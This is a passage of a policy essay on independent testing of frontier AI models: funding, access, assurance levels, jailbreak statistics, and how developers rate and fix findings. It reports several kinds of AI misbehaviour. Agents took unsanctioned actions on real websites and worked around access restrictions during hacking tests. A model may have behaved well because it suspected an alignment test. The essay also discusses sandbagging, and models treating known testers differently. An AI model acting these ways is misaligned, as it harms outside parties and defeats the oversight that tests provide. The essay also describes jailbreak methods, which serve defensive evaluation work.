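METR acknowledges that its work's dependence on good relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful editor would do the same, but the report does not settle the important question of whether METR would have cut an equally weak claim that flattered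 a company.

METR stands by its conclusions but accepts that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". This admission counts in METR's favor because few testers publish anything similar, but the other testers' silence isn't evidence that they faced less pressure. A reader commented below the report's summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation, which is probably true as long as testing is voluntary.

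METR had somewhat better terms for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Evaluators inside the company

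By then METR was also working inside Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed.

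The argument for embedding evaluators with a developer is that they get more access than outside testers. An ordinary outside tester receives a nearly finished model and whatever documents the developer chooses to send. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model take shape in training, follow the decisions about its release, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished material and share their conclusions with the public.

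More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what credible embedding would require in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their letter has five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never pay them according to their findings.
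- Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact only for a limited time and on specified grounds, such as security and privacy.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and can count on continued funding after unflattering findings.
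- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, except to the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that no company uses its coding product, Claude Code, on a larger scale than Accenture. That looks like other significant business, so the appointment seems to fail the letter's first condition. As a global firm, Accenture could survive losing one client far more easily than a small nonprofit could. But its staff use Claude every day, and its customers hire it to deploy AI, so it benefits commercially when customers trust Claude. American nuclear regulators faced a similar problem when a company that guarded power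 plants also supplied the mock attackers who tested the guards.

METR has no comparable business with Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators began working at Anthropic in October with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Critics had objected to METR's role a month earlier. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and that comparing it to a bank supervisor is badly misleading. Bank supervisors work for the government, which can punish a bank that breaks the rules. METR works at Anthropic's invitation, and its staff know that the company can withdraw it.

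Gyges is right that embedded evaluators have no authority to stop a company from breaking a commitment, even when they discover that it has. The staffing objection is weaker, because six people with good access can learn a great deal about a few important decisions, even though they cannot watch everything the company does. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the further problem of ensuring that access produces useful results. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still publish nothing that outsiders can check.

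A more radical objection is that such arrangements delay real oversight. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only when the law requires both independent audits and a response to worrying results, and that they draw effort away from passing such laws. The signatories of the letter say embedding complements broader outside oversight and does not replace it. Their position is consistent, but they cannot stop a company from citing its embedded evaluators as a reason to reject regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

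Whether evaluators lose access by keeping their distance from a developer depends on who grants the access. In METR's pilot, the companies shared raw reasoning and internal models with a group they trusted, and they would probably have shared less with a stranger. A bank supervisor does not need the bank's trust, because the law entitles the supervisor to see the records. Under voluntary testing, evaluators therefore give up some distance to gain access, and mandatory access would largely remove the need to do so. The pilot also suggests that access and independence can improve together, since METR reports more of both than in earlier outside evaluations.

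### Whether the leading evaluators are too much alike

Some critics think testers have ties to the AI industry beyond their contracts. Bak-Coleman argues that wealthy donors, their foundations and a revolving door of staff connect many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members to the industry. Gyges makes a more detailed argument about METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). Gyges describes the foundation's main funders as investors in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR also received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the donors always meant this money for METR but admits he cannot prove it.

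Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The movement's critics fear that evaluators might go easy on friends who work at a developer, or that they might share the developer's view of which risks matter and neglect others, such as discrimination. If evaluators share that view, hiring several of them would provide fewer independent opinions than there are evaluators.

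METR responds to doubts about its independence mainly by disclosing its ties to AI companies. It has reported that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers payment worth millions. That criticism seems harsh when the free use is for testing, because nobody can test a model without running it, but fairer when it is for METR's other research. METR's conduct is better evidence about its independence than its funding history. It told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, which a tester anxious to please would probably have played down.

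Disclosure does nothing about shared blind spots, however. The letter's second condition addresses them by requiring several organizations with different viewpoints. The letter's signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, and staff of METR and SecureBio. Anthropic has so far chosen METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Accenture and Hugging Face would bring different outlooks, but a developer that wanted to meet the condition fully would also appoint a group that studies everyday harms. It would also help if testers reproduced each other's work, because their social connections matter much less when two groups with different funders and beliefs run the same test and get the same result.

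### Who should pay

Having the developer pay the tester is the simplest arrangement and creates the most direct conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper also cites research showing that such incentives systematically biased financial audits in favor of management. Anthropic agrees that direct payment is not ideal. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying Accenture itself because neither exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

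Philanthropy removes the fee but can bring in donors' interests, as the dispute over METR shows. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called it unpredictable and insufficient. But METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Smaller and less well-connected groups may struggle to raise as much.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund instead. Each leading developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to pay testers that the nonprofit chose. Testers would have a protected channel for reporting interference and would rotate between companies after a set period. Having the nonprofit choose the testers matters more than having it handle the money, because a developer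 that pays into the fund but still picks its own tester keeps most of its influence. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would similarly separate funding the testers from choosing them. Rotation would be harder to arrange, because few groups are qualified and each would need time to learn a new company's systems.

Government testing removes the commercial relationship between tester and developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed American framework, suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. It also notes that the framework would let developers release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so the strength of the test would depend on the agency's capacity. The American center's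 yearly budget is about one-seventh of what METR raised in six months.

| Source of money | Who chooses the tester | Main pressure on the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | The developer | Losing a client |
| Philanthropy | Usually the developer, which decides whom to admit | Donors' investments and beliefs |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Companies that threaten to stop contributing |
| Government | A public agency | Small budgets and changes in policy |

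A pooled fund with compulsory contributions looks best for private testers, and government testing looks best for work that involves classified information. But under either arrangement, testers still depend on developers to invite them back. A developer that disliked the British or American institute's findings could decline to renew its voluntary agreement. Until the law guarantees access, a developer could reduce this pressure by appointing each tester for a fixed term of two or three years, removing testers only for stated causes such as a security breach, and publishing those terms at the start.

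## Setting the terms of a test and reading its result

Even a tester with a secure appointment can report only on the system it received and the attacks it had time to try. Its agreement with the developer sets those limits. A reader told that testers found no serious weakness needs to know which version they tested, with which safeguards, for how long and with what tools.

### What the agreement decides

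Choosing which snapshot to test involves a trade-off between time and realism. An early snapshot leaves weeks for testing and repairs, but the developer will keep changing the model. A nearly finished one closely resembles the product but may arrive only days before launch. Developers can supply both, which lets testers do most of their work on the early version and repeat the tests with the most worrying results on the late one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

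Brundage and colleagues argue that setting an upper limit on a system's risks depends on testing a version without safeguards. Testers learn most when they can switch off each safeguard separately. Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a weapon, and still refuses 95 with its filter off. Its training accounts for most of the refusals, so a criminal who gets past the filter gains little. If the model refuses only 10 without the filter, a criminal who gets past it can get help with the other 90.

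Access to a model's written reasoning can change how testers interpret a good score. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52% of these samples, found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. The model may have behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the correct answers.

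Tools and computing budget matter most for agents. OpenAI uses the word "harness" for the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. A model that never finishes a long task in a simple harness may finish it in a good one. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An agreement that caps a tester's use of the model can therefore make the model look less capable than it is.

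Most tests are short. Brundage and colleagues say a typical limited assessment takes a few weeks to a few months. METR's pilot with four companies ran through February and March 2026, and OpenAI's outside red-teamers had several months with GPT-4o in 2024. A tight deadline is less of a problem for automated attacks, because a program can make thousands of attempts overnight. It is more of a problem for people who have to learn how a filter reacts and then invent a way past it.

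Access to staff saves some of that time. An engineer may be able to tell within minutes whether an odd refusal came from the model, a filter or a faulty connection, while an outsider could spend a day finding out. Brundage and colleagues want developers to answer auditors' questions promptly and give auditors enough computing power to rerun tests. They also want independent mediators to settle disputes about access quickly, since a developer could otherwise argue until the launch date. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

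To keep developers from tuning models to the test questions, Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments where testers can run a model without the developer seeing the tests or the testers copying the model. OpenMined, which makes software for such environments, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

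OpenAI published its advice on outside evaluations in May 2026. It wants each report to state what claim the test was meant to support and what evidence there is that the result is valid. The appropriate setup depends on the claim:

- To find out what a model can do, testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them.
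- To find out whether safeguards hold, they should make the strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of adversary could afford.

The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards met the last standard. The institute's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied their universal jailbreak throughout long sessions. OpenAI acknowledges that simpler prompting would have supported only a narrower claim about the safeguards and might not have revealed how serious the weakness was.

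Five problems can make a score misleading. A model looks more capable than it is if it exploits a shortcut in the task, as GPT-5.4 did in METR's time-horizon test, or if it saw the answers in its training data. It looks less capable than it is if it refuses some of the tasks, if some tasks are impossible because of missing files or unfair scoring, or if it deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"). For safety purposes, understating ability is usually worse, because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. OpenAI wants evaluators to check for all five problems every time, by reviewing samples of what the model did, and to report how any confirmed cases changed the score.

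OpenAI proposes that standards require evaluators to describe the tasks, the exact system they tested, the budget, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, and their validity checks. For its own models, it gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex.

The advice is more credible because following it will often make OpenAI's own models look more dangerous. OpenAI correctly warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is, but a developer could use this warning to dismiss almost any successful attack as something no real criminal would pay for. The parties can prevent that argument by agreeing on the attacker's budget before testing starts. The playbook also leaves open how to test for misalignment, sets no terms for independence (which AEF-1 covers), and has no separate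 item for differences between the tested and released versions of a model.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell whether a result came from a three-week test through an ordinary interface or a year of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

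| Level | Main access | Duration | What auditors can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, control over its filters, a few internal documents | A few weeks to a small number of months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Months at least | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
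| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

The paper gives these costs as loose, very uncertain estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of current practice, which only some very recent assessments had reached. They wanted every frontier developer to be audited at AAL-1 or higher, and those with the most advanced systems to move up to AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

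The paper's example conclusions show how much the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion depends heavily on what the company told the auditor and covers almost nothing outside the tested system. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure, but even this auditor assumes that the company isn't actively lying.

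METR's evaluators inside Anthropic, who arrived after the paper appeared, seem to have at least as much access as an AAL-2 auditor. But an AAL-2 audit also reproduces some of the company's tests and checks that the tested models are the ones in use, and an evaluator with an employee's access might do neither. The levels measure skill only indirectly, partly through accreditation, so readers need separate evidence of the testers' ability.

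### What a clean result means

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model, and all of them fail. The true success rate may be zero, or it may be so low that 300 attempts happened to miss it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual method is to find the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the method were used on many models, the bound would be too low at most one time in twenty.

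If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, criminals who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Successes that 10,000 attempts could still produce |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

(The first two rows use the exact formula, because 3/n is slightly too high for small samples.)

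A low success rate can still be serious if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs 50 cents and 1% of attempts work, a success costs $50 on average. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports give both the success rate and, where evaluators can measure it, the expected cost of a success.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that criminals' attempts will resemble the testers', and neither is likely. If the 300 attempts were small variations on one idea, they are closer to a single attempt than to 300. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and put their effort into whatever nearly worked. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, others can copy it, and the success rate jumps from nearly zero to nearly 100%. The 3/n rule is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty left after a clean result.

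A developer that monitors accounts may ban an attacker after a few dozen suspicious requests, so 10,000 attempts would take hundreds of accounts. A tester whose account is exempt from bans will not face this obstacle and may overstate the danger. The agreement should specify whether monitoring is on during the test.

### How much several teams add

More attempts by the same people won't help with an attack that none of them has thought of, but another team might think of it. If three teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66%. A fourth team raises this to 76%, and it takes nine to pass 95%.

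How many flaws several teams find together depends heavily on whether their searches are independent. Suppose every team looks for the same half of a model's flaws, with a 60% chance of finding each one, and no team considers the kinds that make up the other half. Each team finds 30% of all the flaws on average, but three teams together find only about 47%, and no number of similar teams will find more than half. A developer that already employs two groups with the same training and methods would probably gain more from an unusual third group than from another excellent one of the same kind.

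The overlap between teams' findings also helps estimate how much they missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, which suggests it found about half of all the flaws, so there are roughly 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different flaws, so both teams probably missed about 4. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to look in the same places. A developer could publish it without describing any of the flaws.

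### When the released system is different

A clean result for a snapshot may not apply to the product, even if the developer does no further training. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the system around it changes. A developer can give the model new standing instructions, connect it to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to another model. Any of these changes can make misuse noticeably easier. Anthropic, for example, changed its filters between its invited test and its public contest.

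A test can also assess the best-known product accurately and miss a riskier one. Developers keep many versions at once, including research models, early builds for partners, custom versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good result for the flagship model is therefore weak evidence about the others, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

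At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models to confirm that they match. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Testers might write that their result holds until the developer changes the biology filter or gives the model access to a laboratory's ordering system. As a simpler precaution, testers could repeat a sample of their attacks on the public product, through an ordinary account, in the week after launch. If an attack that failed on the snapshot now works, the earlier result no longer applies.

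### When the model recognizes the tester

Models may also treat testers differently from other users. In a study that the research group Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues measured how Claude's behavior changes with the user's identity. They used Claude Code, which shows the model a logged-in user's email address, and created 280 profiles in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with who was asking. Claude predicted its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers, and responded to borderline requests.

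The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about equally often, but stopped to reason about them 10 percentage points more often. With the invented employees, Claude's confidence and grades shifted in the same direction but by less, so an employer's name alone seems to have some effect.

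A few people produced much larger shifts. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 points. Its rate of substantive help with borderline requests was 8.1 points higher for her than for ordinary users, and 13 points lower for the linguist Emily Bender. A famous tester could therefore find a model more or less dangerous than a stranger would. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin.

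Reading the model's reasoning would rarely expose the effect. In the main experiments with Claude, an automated judge found that the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and being in an evaluation in 1.5%. The effect was more visible when Zhong and colleagues described some invented employees of AI companies as people who red-team Claude for misbehavior. Claude's confidence also fell, and for some of these profiles its reasoning mentioned the evaluation in 48% of responses.

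The study mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they respond to fixed prompts, so it doesn't show that a model would hide a dangerous ability from a tester it recognized. Shifts of one or two points would seldom change the result of a safety test. But a related problem has affected audits of political bias. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that standard questionnaires, which usually place leading models on the political left, partly measure how the models adjust their answers to suit the person they think is asking.

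An easy partial remedy is for testers to keep their names, email addresses and employers out of everything the model sees, since the developer has to know who they are but the model doesn't. They can also repeat part of the test under several ordinary identities. If the results differ, the report should give both sets of results.

### Tests that reach real systems

Tests of hacking agents can harm people outside the test. On July 25, 2026, the UK institute began an exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had turned off the safeguards against hacking and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of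 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise three times would have had about an even chance of seeing no such actions.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events the institute identified. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on August 3.

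The security company Irregular ran exercises in which AI agents were supposed to have no internet access. Their instructions said so, but a setup error connected them. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the simulation.

Testers do not always notice such incidents quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models during exercises built by a single partner, where a similar error had left internet access on. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. A much wider search of roughly 481 million records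 found nothing else as serious.

More cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). The UK institute also no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

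These precautions are sensible, but they make the tests less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up a recent software flaw or download the right tool, so it may fail at something a criminal's agent would manage. Testers can restore some realism by supplying local copies of common tools and websites. When a test needs the live internet, the agreement should list the sites the agent may use, name someone to monitor the test as it runs, and set the conditions for stopping it. OpenAI has said that its review of outside testing will cover monitoring, stop conditions, password handling and how quickly testers report incidents.

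The incidents also show why testers need legal protection, and why a contract can provide only some of it. A developer can promise not to sue testers or close their accounts if they follow the agreed rules, but that promise does not bind a prosecutor or the owner of a website that an agent breaks into by mistake. Researchers who test a public product without a contract have even less protection, because attacking its safeguards may violate the terms that every customer accepts.

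Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbors for good-faith testing, and want them to avoid a "liability gap". If a law fully protected the tester and the developer had no duty to pay, the owner of a website damaged in a test could not claim compensation from anyone. Protection should therefore depend on following established practice, such as isolating the test and reporting accidents promptly. Someone should also carry insurance for the harm that still occurs, as testers of European banks must. It makes most sense for the developer that wants the test to pay for this insurance.

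## What developers do with a finding

Once testers hand over a finding, they control little of what happens next. The developer decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, who repairs it and whether customers can use the model in the meantime. Companies organize the work differently, but a finding normally passes through seven steps.

| Step | Who decides | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
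| Confirmation | Engineers who try to reproduce the attack | The company dismisses a flaw that someone later exploits |
| Severity rating | The developer's safety staff | Outsiders rate the same flaw very differently |
| Owner | The developer's managers | The report moves between teams and nobody repairs the flaw |
| Fix | The team that owns the flaw | The patch blocks the reported input but not a close variant |
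| Retest | The tester, if the developer supplies the final version | No outsider has confirmed the fix |
| Release | The developer's leadership | The model launches with a serious flaw still open |
| Monitoring | The developer's security staff | The company learns of misuse late, or from the victim |

The tester has a say only in the retest. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside tests as informing the release decision, but the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

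### Confirming a flaw

Confirmation is often quick, because engineers can run the tester's attack themselves. But people can wrongly dismiss a flaw when they consider it alone. In July 2025, the American center, then called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the center found two flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, its experts combined them with a weakness in the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

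OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the center's report. If the experts had stopped at their first conclusion, the flaws would probably have stayed open. An engineer reading a report about only one of the flaws could have made the same mistake. Before closing a report as harmless, engineers should therefore check it against the other open reports.

### A dispute over severity

Developers have no common scale for rating jailbreaks. To rate jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak worked on several prohibited requests. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it then tried the jailbreak on longer hacking exercises and gave the highest priority to jailbreaks that let an agent carry out a long series of actions.

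The lack of a common scale had serious consequences for Anthropic in June 2026. On June 9, it released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

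Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The officials tried for hours the next day to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. They then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version of the model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

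Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. The company tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. CyberScoop reported that the government was alarmed because, if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

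Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria give a mixed result when applied to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Users get much more than existing tools offer | Low, since eight other models could write the same demonstration |
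| Breadth | The jailbreak works for many kinds of attack | Low, by Anthropic's account, because it exposed only routine defensive work |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | Probably high, since Anthropic officials called it relatively simple |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Low at first, but high once the press had described it |

Both sides could have cited this table. Anthropic relied on the first two rows, and an official worried about foreign hackers could have relied on the last two. The criteria will settle such disputes only if they come with a rule for combining the scores and a threshold for action. Anthropic has said what it would do only in the extreme case. If attackers were using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks, for example, it would begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

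The first criterion has another weakness. It compares a jailbroken model with the tools already available, so a flaw's score falls whenever someone releases a stronger model, even if nobody has fixed the flaw. The comparison is reasonable for deciding what to repair first, but the developer makes it and has an interest in a low score. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison for any flaw that might justify withdrawing a model.

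### Fixing the flaw and checking the fix

Which team should handle a finding depends on where the safeguards failed. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI says some reports led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in policy enforcement, and others to more training for its classifiers, the small AI systems that scan conversations for harmful content. The repairs therefore required at least three kinds of specialist, and a flaw reported to the wrong team could easily have gone unfixed until after the launch. OpenAI gives a repair time only for the American center's two flaws.

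Both institutes also tested several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company patched some of them individually, but restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak to address the whole class of weakness. Restructuring takes more work than patching but gives much better protection. A developer that patches only the reported attack may need another patch when someone changes the attack slightly.

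Almost everything the public knows about the speed and quality of the repairs comes from the companies that made them, because the government testers have published little about this work. The AI Security Institute says that its biological tests with the two companies revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks. NIST refers readers to the companies' posts for details of the improvements.

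The published success rates for repairs cover only the reported attacks, not variations on them. OpenAI's automated attackers found a universal jailbreak that let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite its safeguards. After OpenAI did further work on the safeguards, the figure for that attack fell to zero. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The American center tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

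When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had already found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the repair may have mainly changed which model helps the user. That supports Anthropic's view that the flaw was minor, but it also means that the classifier probably did more to satisfy the government than to stop hackers. The classifier also blocks more of legitimate programmers' harmless requests.

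The retest of OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 was more informative, because the institute kept looking for new attacks as the company made repairs. OpenAI reports that the institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

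The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it sent back for retesting in April 2026 had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final setup worked. OpenAI released the model anyway and disclosed the problem in the system card. It had some other evidence, since the final setup blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from its other outside testers. But those testers had not necessarily found the institute's attack, so nobody outside the company had confirmed that the most serious known flaw was fixed. Getting that confirmation would have required only sending a corrected version and waiting a few days for the result.

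Testers can make narrow repairs easier to detect by withholding some variants of an attack at first. A tester with ten working variants could report five, wait for the repair, try the other five, and then report those too. If the repair blocks all five reported variants but only two of the others, the developer has fixed the examples and left most of the weakness in place. The delay should be brief, because criminals may find the withheld variants independently. SecureBio guards against a similar problem in its evaluations by forbidding developers to train models on any part of its tests.

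### How often safeguards still fail

Published tests show that the best safeguards have become much harder to break, but the tests rarely measure the same thing. A large public contest in 2025 counted successful attempts, while government testers usually report how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| When | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Public contest against 22 AI agents | More than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded |
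| 2025 | UK institute, two models released six months apart | A universal jailbreak took minutes on one and several hours on the other |
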